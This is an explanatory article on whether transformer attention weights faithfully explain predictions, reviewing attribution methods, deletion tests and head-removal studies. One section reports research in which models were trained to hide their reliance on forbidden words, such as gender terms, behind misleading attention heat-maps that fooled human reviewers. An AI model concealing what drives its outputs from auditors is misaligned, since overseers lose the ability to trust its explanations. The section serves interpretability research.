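# Attention weights, feature importance and additive models in transformers

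## What are attention weights, feature attributions and additive models?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or word pieces), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and updates these vectors over a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and every token has a weight, so it is easy to colour the words of a sentence by weight and read the result as a map of which words mattered. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, already hoped that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

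Feature attribution methods score how much each input feature, usually a token in transformers, contributes to a prediction. Attention weights can be used as these scores without extra computation, since the model already produces them. Other methods calculate scores by taking derivatives, deleting words, or fitting a simpler model to the transformer's outputs. Most of these methods treat the scores as terms of a sum, whereas attention computes a weighted average. Much of the argument over how to explain transformers comes from this difference.

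### One attention head, step by step

Take a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token in training. An attention head multiplies each embedding by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ and divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$. Softmax, a function that exponentiates a list of scores and divides by their total, turns the results into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the head returns the weighted average of the value vectors $v_j$:

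$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The square root is there to help training. The dot product of two random vectors with unit-variance components has variance $d_k$, so scores tend to grow with $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes. Dividing by the total matters more here, because it means that a higher score for one token lowers the weight of all the others.

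Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging reduces "effective resolution" and countered this by running eight heads in parallel in every layer, then joining their outputs and projecting the result to full width. Their encoder has six such layers, so it computes 48 attention weights for each ordered pair of tokens. Anyone who shows a single attention value for a word has therefore either picked one head or averaged over several.

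The layer then adds the heads' output to token $i$'s previous vector. This skip connection carries the token's own information forward without any attention weight. Next, a feed-forward network, made up of two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, processes each position separately. From the second layer on, the vector at position $j$ already contains information from other tokens, so a weight on position $j$ is no longer simply a weight on word $j$, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*.

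After the last layer, a classification head takes the vector of a single token as input. In BERT, an encoder model, this is the start token CLS, which precedes every input. In GPT-2, a decoder model, it is the last token, because each position in a decoder gives zero attention weight to later tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. The head produces one number per class. With two classes, the difference between the numbers is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to that of "negative". *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the log odds as the output to explain, written $F(t)$ for a token sequence $t$.

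### Two tokens

A simplified example has one head and two tokens, with single numbers as values and no skip connection or feed-forward part. Token A has attention 0.8 and value 1, and token B has attention 0.2 and value 2. The output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

If we delete A, softmax has only one score left to normalise, so B's weight becomes 1 and the output rises to 2. If we delete B instead, the output falls to 1. The leave-one-out score of a token is the output on the full input minus the output without that token, so A scores 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 and B scores 1.2 − 1 = +0.2. Including A lowers the output, even though A has four times B's attention weight and a positive value.

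The algebra behind this is short. If $y$ is the output, removing token $j$ and renormalising the other weights gives a leave-one-out score of

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(v_j - y)$$

The attention weight sets the size of the effect. The sign depends on whether the token's value is above or below the average. Attention weights are never negative, so they don't indicate the sign.

### Additive models

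An additive model gives each token a number and sums the numbers:

$$F(t) = b + \sum_i w_i(t_i)$$

Here $b$ is an offset and $w_i(t_i)$ is the weight of token $t_i$ at position $i$. When the weights don't depend on position, the model is linear. For example, "superb" might add 2 and "dull" subtract 1.5 wherever they occur. Such models are easy to explain because each term depends on only one token, so a list of the weights describes the model completely. Deleting a word from a linear model's input lowers the output by exactly that word's weight.

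An additive model can match the two-token head on the three inputs. With $b$ = 1.8, $w(A)$ = −0.8 and $w(B)$ = 0.2, the formula returns 1.2, 2 and 1. This is unsurprising, because the additive model has three free parameters to fit three outputs. But if the input is A twice, the head still returns 1, the average of 1 and 1, while the additive model returns 0.2. Leemann and colleagues used repeated tokens like these to prove that transformers cannot represent additive models, except in trivial cases.

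### How attribution methods score a token

Some methods use the gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding, which gives the change in output per small change in the embedding. The gradient's length measures how sensitive the output is to that token, and its dot product with the embedding, known as gradient × input, gives a signed score. Gradients fail where the output has flattened out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. This function rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient attributes none of this increase to $x$.

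Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there" (for text, often the zero vector). The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input $x$ and multiplies by the distance covered in each coordinate:

$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The $\alpha$ in this formula is the position on the line and is unrelated to attention. The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding coordinates.

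Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the prediction score and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every input has a share. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, applied LRP to text classifiers, where a positive share counts for the class and a negative share against it.

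Other methods need only the model's outputs. The simplest is leave-one-out, which runs the model once on the full text and once for each token left out. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes many random subsets of the words and records the output each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples close to the original text, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. A simple model fitted for this purpose is called a surrogate model, and its fidelity is how accurately it predicts the change in the original model's output when the input changes.

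SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. Start with no tokens, add them one at a time, note how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives, and average that change over every possible order of arrival. For $n$ tokens, with $v(S)$ the output when only the subset $S$ is present, the score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

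An exact answer requires evaluating all $2^n$ subsets, so in practice software samples them. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME, LRP and several Shapley-based methods all give explanations of the form $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. This is an additive model of the tokens' presence, however the $\phi_i$ are computed.

The scores depend on what "absent" means. A softmax over no tokens has no output, so someone has to choose one for the two-token head. If the chosen value is 0, the Shapley value of A is the mean of 1 (when A is added first) and −0.8 (when A is added second), which is 0.1, and B gets 1.1. If the chosen value is 1.8, A gets −0.8 and B gets 0.2, the same as their leave-one-out scores. This choice alone changes A from a small positive influence to a large negative one in the same model. Sarpong and Commey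 (2026), whose survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* covers all these families, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a heat-map means little until its maker states those assumptions.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and deletion tests

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A heat-map can be plausible without being faithful. They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

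Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because raters who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They argue that better decisions by users cannot show this either, and imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking heat-maps and do better at their task, even though the highlighted tokens had no special role in the prediction.

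Jacovi and Goldberg also write that heat-maps rest on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. This is again the additive model, and according to them it underlies how people read both attention maps and LIME scores.

Deletion tests try to measure faithfulness without a human judge. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer, define two of them. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on input $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the explanation ranks highest. Then

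$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's probability for its predicted class drops when the top tokens are removed, which should be a lot if the explanation is faithful. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the top tokens are kept, which should be small. DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens so that the results don't depend on a single cut-off.

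If the outputs of the two-token head are log odds, 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.77, 2 to 0.88 and 1 to 0.73. Attention ranks A first. The sufficiency of A is 0.04, which is good, since A alone nearly reproduces the prediction. Its comprehensiveness is −0.11, because removing A makes the model more confident. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative value counter-intuitive if the removed tokens really were the reason for the prediction. In a head that averages, comprehensiveness is negative whenever the top token's value is below the mean.

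Their own baselines show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. On film reviews, with a classifier that combined BERT, a recurrent network and a single attention layer, attention agreed better than LIME with the evidence people had marked (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect). But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.19 against 0.13).

Deletion tests have a weakness that changing the cut-off doesn't fix. A review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova warn that the probability may fall because the text is unusual rather than because the missing words were important.

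## What happened when attention weights were tested as explanations?

Most of the early tests, from 2019, used models simpler than a transformer, usually a BiLSTM. This is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a classifier takes the weighted average as input. Because each word has only one weight, researchers don't have to choose a head or average over layers, so this should be an easy case for reading weights as importance. But each word's hidden state also contains information from the words around it.

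### Do the weights agree with other scores?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) expected that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained BiLSTMs on seven two-class tasks, including judging film reviews, sorting news articles and recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. They also covered question answering and natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

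They ranked the words in each test text by attention weight, by a gradient score (in effect, the absolute value of gradient × input), and by the absolute value of the leave-one-out score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

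Across tasks, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out scores. On the IMDB film reviews, the average for gradients was 0.37, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about two in three pairs of words, compared with one in two by chance. The disagreement can't be explained by attention weights having no sign, because the gradient and leave-one-out scores were also unsigned here.

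When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. So τ can detect agreement where it exists, and the lower values with the BiLSTM are probably due to its hidden states. Each hidden state mixes information from several words, but the heat-map shows its attention weight over a single word.

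Jain and Wallace acknowledge that Kendall's τ is lowered by words that hardly affect the prediction, because their order is close to random and they make up most of a long review. They reply that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet τ was higher for that pair than for attention and leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average. They also concede that attention may agree with the other scores on only the top few words. The experiments don't settle this, and it matters because many readers of a heat map look only at the darkest words.

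### Can other weights give the same prediction?

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had received a large share of the attention.

Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. In every dataset, they found many texts with alternative weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest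 on "waste" and the alternative weights were highest on "was", while the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the output, so a heat-map of either set of weights would be misleading.

Diabetes was an exception. When the model recognised the disease, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of diabetes, so moving attention away from them changes the prediction sharply.

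These experiments show that, given the hidden states, a prediction often doesn't require a particular heat-map, but not that the trained model would ever produce the alternative heat-maps. Jain and Wallace note that the alternative weights might be very unlikely under the attention layer.

### Erasing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim. They checked only whether the weights rank the importance of the vectors that the attention layer averages, not of the input words. To erase a vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one, and ran the classifier again. We used the same deletion in the two-token head, where removing A raised B's weight to 1.

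Serrano and Smith used one topic dataset (Yahoo Answers) and three sets of reviews, each with five or ten classes. Some models had one attention layer over all words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. In the hierarchical models, Serrano and Smith tested only the layer over sentences.

Erasing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random item, and the exceptions mostly occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two erasures often had almost the same effect. With the hierarchical recurrent model on Yahoo Answers, erasing the top sentence changed the predicted class in 8.7 per cent of cases where erasing a random sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 1.3 per cent. In 89.6 per cent of cases neither erasure changed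 the class, although the texts had only about six sentences on average. This may be partly because the sentences are redundant. If several of them each reveal that a question is about sport, the model can lose any one and still predict the same class.

Redundancy makes single erasures hard to interpret, so Serrano and Smith also erased items one after another until the predicted class flipped. If the weights rank importance correctly, going down the attention ranking should flip the class after few removals. They compared it with three other rankings:

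- random order
- the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

In models with an encoder, the attention ranking usually did better than random order but often did worse than the gradient ranking. In every such model, the gradient ranking gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In ten of the 16 models, it gave the smaller set for more than half of the texts. Unlike the attention weight alone, the gradient depends on what each vector contributes to the decision.

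This test addresses a concern about the correlation experiments because it doesn't assume that the gradient measures importance correctly. If a smaller set of erasures than the one given by the attention ranking flips the class, it is a counterexample to that ranking, regardless of how the set was chosen.

The encoder again made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder and attention over hundreds of words, the predicted class often flipped only after most of the items were removed. It flipped much sooner when the encoding of each word drew on only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still without an encoder. Without an encoder, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

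### Weights that the model never learned to use

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the shuffled and adversarial weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other parts, and they depend on each other. Overwriting the weights after training therefore damages the model, and the damaged model's behaviour is weak evidence about the original. Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights separately for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom. A two-class model reduces the text to one number, and an average IMDB review has 179 weights that can be adjusted to reach it, so many sets of weights can be expected to work.

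"Attention is not not Explanation" argues that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. That is enough for someone who wants a plausible rationale, but not for someone who wants to know which words the model used, because different attention weights could highlight other words for the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using BiLSTMs on six of the two-class tasks. First, they trained models that gave every word equal weight. On the two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). They dropped both datasets, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". We can learn little about attention in general from shuffling the weights on these datasets, because the models do about as well with equal weights.

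Next, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were stable on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review sentences. They varied widely on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the distant alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for these texts less impressive. This variation also means that attention weights from one training run may not hold for the next, even if each set is faithful to its own model.

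In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used fixed attention weights from the trained BiLSTM to average the word vectors of a simpler model, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) that processes each word separately. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model.

For the fourth test they trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions with different attention. For each text, its loss was

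$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the new model's prediction $\hat y_a$ is from the original $\hat y_b$. The second rewards distance between the two sets of attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much this distance counts. Here one set of parameters has to produce the deviant weights for all texts, so the weights can't be chosen separately for each text.

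The table gives the F1 scores from these tests, except for the comparison of random starting points. The last column uses weights from the adversarially trained model with $\lambda$ = 0.001.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | MLP, uniform weights | MLP, its own learned weights | MLP, weights from the BiLSTM | MLP, weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
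| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the MLP performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. This does not show that the weights are faithful, because a word can be useful for predicting the label in general without being what the BiLSTM relied on for a particular text.

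The adversarial training partly succeeded. On IMDB, a model with an F1 of 0.906 had weights that diverged from the original by 0.405 on average, and a larger $\lambda$ raised the divergence to 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905. Complete models can therefore have very different heat-maps and nearly the same accuracy, though Wiegreffe and Pinter show that the weights are harder to move than the text-by-text search had suggested. On diabetes, F1 fell more, to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646.

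The adversary's weights guided the MLP poorly on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the original weights capture something that the adversary's weights do not. On IMDB, however, the adversary's weights gave scores of 0.905 in their own BiLSTM and 0.700 in the MLP, probably because the BiLSTM's hidden states had already spread the evidence across the text, so the placement of the weights mattered little. If so, the result supports using ordinary attention to identify useful words, but it also suggests that a recurrent model may not need to attend to the words it uses.

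### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, shared the objection to weights altered after training, and extended it to the erasures of Serrano and Smith. They trained models whose own weights conceal what the models use. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

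$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \alpha^\top m\right)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for forbidden words and 0 for the rest, so the bracket is the total attention weight on permitted words. The penalty is 0.69$\lambda$ if forbidden words receive half the attention and 4.6$\lambda$ if they receive 99 per cent. The loss does not penalise the model for using forbidden words in other ways.

The experiment requires tasks in which the forbidden words matter. In one task, the model had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, which made gender a useful clue. In another, the label was the gender of the pronouns. In a third, each input combined a film review with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. All the words in the review were forbidden, and no model could do better than guessing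 without them.

"Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations" was one of the few papers from 2019 to test a transformer, BERT. It blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words, so that only the CLS token could attend to both groups, and penalised the head in which CLS attended most to the forbidden words. In the surgeon task, the forbidden words were gender words. Without the penalty, they drew 99.7 per cent of that head's attention, and accuracy was 97.2 per cent. With it, their share fell below 0.001 per cent and accuracy was 97.1 per cent. A BERT trained without the gender words reached only 95.0 per cent, so the penalised model must still have been using them. On the film reviews, the forbidden words' share fell from 96.2 to below 0.01 per cent, while accuracy stayed near 91 per cent.

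Reducing the attention weights on relevant words sometimes lowered smaller models' performance more. On the film reviews, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 per cent. In translation from English to German, cutting the attention weight on the matching source words from 20.6 to 1.1 per cent lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 24.4 to 20.6.

Pruthi and colleagues traced how two of the simpler models got round the penalty. In the pronoun task, they set the BiLSTM's weights on forbidden words to zero after training, and it still classified over 99 per cent of texts correctly because the neighbouring hidden states had absorbed information from those words. A model with attention directly over word embeddings can't draw on neighbouring words in this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. It had learned embeddings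 of much greater magnitude for the forbidden words, so even a tiny weight on them affected the output. Pruthi and colleagues do not report how BERT got round the penalty.

The manipulated attention weights also deceived people. Three graduate students judged that gender influenced 66 per cent of the surgeon predictions when they saw ordinary weights, but none when they saw manipulated ones.

The models that Pruthi and colleagues trained answer Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, because they learned to produce the misleading weights themselves. They don't show that ordinary training leads to deception, since the researchers trained them to mislead. But the possibility of deliberate deception may be enough to make an auditor distrust attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues point out that anyone who reads attention as an explanation has to know the model's training objective, and an outside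 auditor may have only the developer's word for it.

### Gradients as a standard, and as a replacement

Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports a stronger objection from Neely and colleagues, who argue that agreement between methods is a good test only if one of them is already nearly right. They found little agreement across a range of attribution methods. So a low correlation can't show by itself which of two methods is at fault. It does show that attention predicts leave-one-out scores poorly, so anyone who uses a heat-map to predict the effect of deleting a word will often be wrong.

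Bastings and Filippova ask why researchers who check attention against gradients don't just use the gradients. They observe that most papers in the debate want to find the input words that mattered most for a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods, which include gradients, LRP and deletion, are designed for this. They usually follow the whole computation from word embedding to output, whereas an attention weight describes a single step in the middle. Convenience is also a weak reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

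The argument is hard to answer for this goal and this user, but it shows only that saliency methods address the right question. Bastings and Filippova grant that some of these methods are unreliable and that a list of token scores explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense. Chaszczewicz describes a test on image classifiers in which Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of trained networks and also trained networks on random labels. Most saliency methods still produced maps that looked much like those of a properly trained network, and only two fully passed. A gradient map used in place of attention therefore still needs to be tested.

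Whether attention weights work as explanations may also depend on the task. Bastings and Filippova cite Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who found that random attention weights hardly affect text classification, while uniform weights badly damage machine translation. Likewise, Wiegreffe and Pinter saw small gains over uniform weights in several classification tasks, and the deceptive translation models lost BLEU. Findings from classification may therefore understate how well attention explains translation models. Even in translation, though, Ding and colleagues (2019) obtained better word alignments from saliency methods than from attention.

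Bastings and Filippova still see a place for research on what attention does inside a model, and give the analysis of individual transformer heads as an example.

### Removing heads from transformers

A transformer has no single weight per word, so several later tests worked with whole heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the output of one head at a time to zero. In a large English–French translation model, only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder made a statistically significant difference, and removing four of these improved the translations. They also removed all but the best head in one layer at a time. This made no significant difference in any layer of BERT fine-tuned for natural language inference, but it lowered the translation model's score by more than 13 BLEU points when applied to the last layer through which the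 decoder attends to the source text.

Removing many heads at once is a harder test than removing one, because a head may seem dispensable only when another can compensate for it. Michel and colleagues ranked all heads by how sensitive the loss was to each, then removed them in order, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20 per cent of the heads from the translation model and 40 per cent from BERT without noticeably reducing performance, but it dropped sharply when they removed more.

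Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads than Michel and colleagues by multiplying each encoder head's output by a learned gate, adding a penalty for open gates, and continuing training. An English–Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 38 of its 48 encoder heads removed. One reason for the difference is that Voita and colleagues let the encoder adapt as it lost heads. Michel and colleagues didn't retrain, so their lower numbers are better evidence of what the original model depended on.

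Voita and colleagues also found that some important heads attend to the previous or next token at least 90 per cent of the time, while others link words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Pruning removed heads with these functions last. LRP mostly gave high relevance to heads that concentrate their attention on one token. One clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which tends to attend to the rarest words in a sentence and had a low average maximum weight. Concentrated attention is therefore a fair but imperfect sign that a head is important.

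Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review this line of work and argue that interventions provide better evidence than heat-maps. The general argument is sound, but several of the review's details conflict with the original papers:

- It gives 70 to 90 per cent as the share of BERT's heads that Michel and colleagues could remove. They reported 40 per cent, and may have been misread, since most heads are indeed dispensable one at a time.
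- It places heads that attend to adjacent tokens among the least important in the study by Voita and colleagues, who found the opposite.
- It credits Serrano and Smith with a correlation of 0.28 between gradient scores and head removal in BERT. They tested neither BERT nor any other transformer.
- It credits Wiegreffe and Pinter with head-removal experiments, but they worked with BiLSTMs that had a single attention layer.

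The review also describes newer work in which Basile and colleagues (2025) suppressed 32 heads and reduced toxic outputs by 34 to 51 per cent. Given the errors above, it would be wise to check these figures in the original paper before relying on them.

Removing a head switches off its attention weights and value vectors together, so it can show that the head matters, but not that the words with the highest weights in its heat-map matter most. A head's importance may also vary. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites recent experiments in which a head's effect depended on the context and on the other heads.

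*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests one reason why some heads produce misleading maps. In its simplified mathematical model of attention, roughly one head per hidden feature is enough, and the rest can be removed with little loss. But softmax weights must sum to one, so in heads that aren't focused on the relevant token, the weight falls on irrelevant ones. A variant of softmax that lets the weights sum to less than one reduced this noise.

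## What does an attention weight leave out within one layer?

A heat-map of attention weights shows each token's share in a head's average. It does not show the value vectors being averaged, which can differ in length and can reinforce or cancel each other. It also does not show whether other weights would have given the same average, or what the model does with that average. These gaps exist even in a single-layer model, where no earlier layer has mixed the tokens.

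### The length of the value vector

After averaging, a head multiplies the result by an output matrix $W^O$, which brings it back to the full width of the model. The order of these two steps makes no difference, so we can apply the matrix to each value vector first:

$$o_i = \Bigl(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Bigr) W^O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = v_j W^O$$

Token $j$ therefore adds the vector $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ to the output. If its projected value vector $\tilde v_j$ is close to zero, the token adds almost nothing, however high its attention weight.

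Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring each token by the length (norm) of this weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\|$. They applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia extracts of about 122 tokens each. In an average head, the standard deviation of $\|\tilde v_j\|$ was 22 per cent of its mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

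This variation in vector length can make heat-maps misleading, because some tokens tend to have short vectors where their weights are high. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for SEP, a token that marks the end of each passage, −0.34 for the start token CLS, and −0.25 for full stops and commas. For ordinary words it was only −0.06, so the variation does little harm there.

The finding helps explain why Clark and colleagues (2019) saw very high attention weights on SEP in BERT, although changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. They suspected that attention to SEP is a way for a head to do nothing. A head's weights must sum to one, and weight on a token with a near-zero value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output.

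Value vectors also reduce the influence of common words. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75). Attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06), so a heat-map of the weights can't show this effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the two measures against human word alignments. They trained a German–English translation model and matched each English word with the German word that scored highest in the decoder's attention to the source text. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with attention weights and 25.0 per cent with lengths. The error rate with lengths was also lower than the saliency result of Ding and colleagues and the 28.4 per cent of fast_align, a program written for word alignment.

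The choice of layer made a larger difference, though. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5 per cent for weights and 60.4 per cent for lengths. The best results also depended on matching the German word with the English word that the decoder had just received as input. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched it with the word that the decoder was about to produce, the best layers had error rates of 47.7 per cent for weights and 41.4 per cent for lengths.

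### The direction of the value vector

A length has no sign. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores, even if they cancel each other out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each token's weighted vector points along the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

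A token's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to that of the output vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to one across all tokens, as attention weights do, but a token with a negative cosine has a negative contribution weight, and other tokens can then have weights above one.

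In the following made-up example, the vectors have two coordinates and the head's output is (0.75, 0).

| Token | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Length of weighted vector | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.7 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.35 | −0.47 |
| "superb" | 0.2 | (4, 1) | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| "plot" | 0.1 | (3, −2) | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The start token has the largest attention weight by a wide margin. But it ranks last by length, just behind "plot", and its contribution weight shows that its contribution opposes those of the other two tokens.

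Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version that uses the summed output of all heads in the layer. These contribution weights sum to one over heads and tokens together, so a head that adds little to that output gets low weights for every token. Attention weights can't show this difference between heads because they sum to one in every head.

To see which factors matter most, they tried to predict the contribution weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B from one or two of the three factors: attention weight, relative length and cosine. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45 per cent of the variance. Multiplying them by the relative length raised this to 58 per cent, while multiplying them by the cosine raised it to 83 per cent. Direction therefore explains more of the variance than length does, but norm-based scores leave it out.

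A contribution weight describes a token's part in the actual output and doesn't predict how the output would change if the token were removed. In the two-token head, A has a contribution weight of 2/3, yet deleting A raises the output because softmax then gives A's attention weight to B.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws much attention but adds little to the result. SEP behaves like this in BERT. In decoder models the sink is usually the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that in LLaMA-3.1-8B this token receives an average attention weight of 0.708 but a contribution weight of only 0.142. The paper prints the same numbers for the 3B model, which looks like a copying error, so they are best treated as approximate. For the 1B model, the two weights are 0.632 and 0.243.

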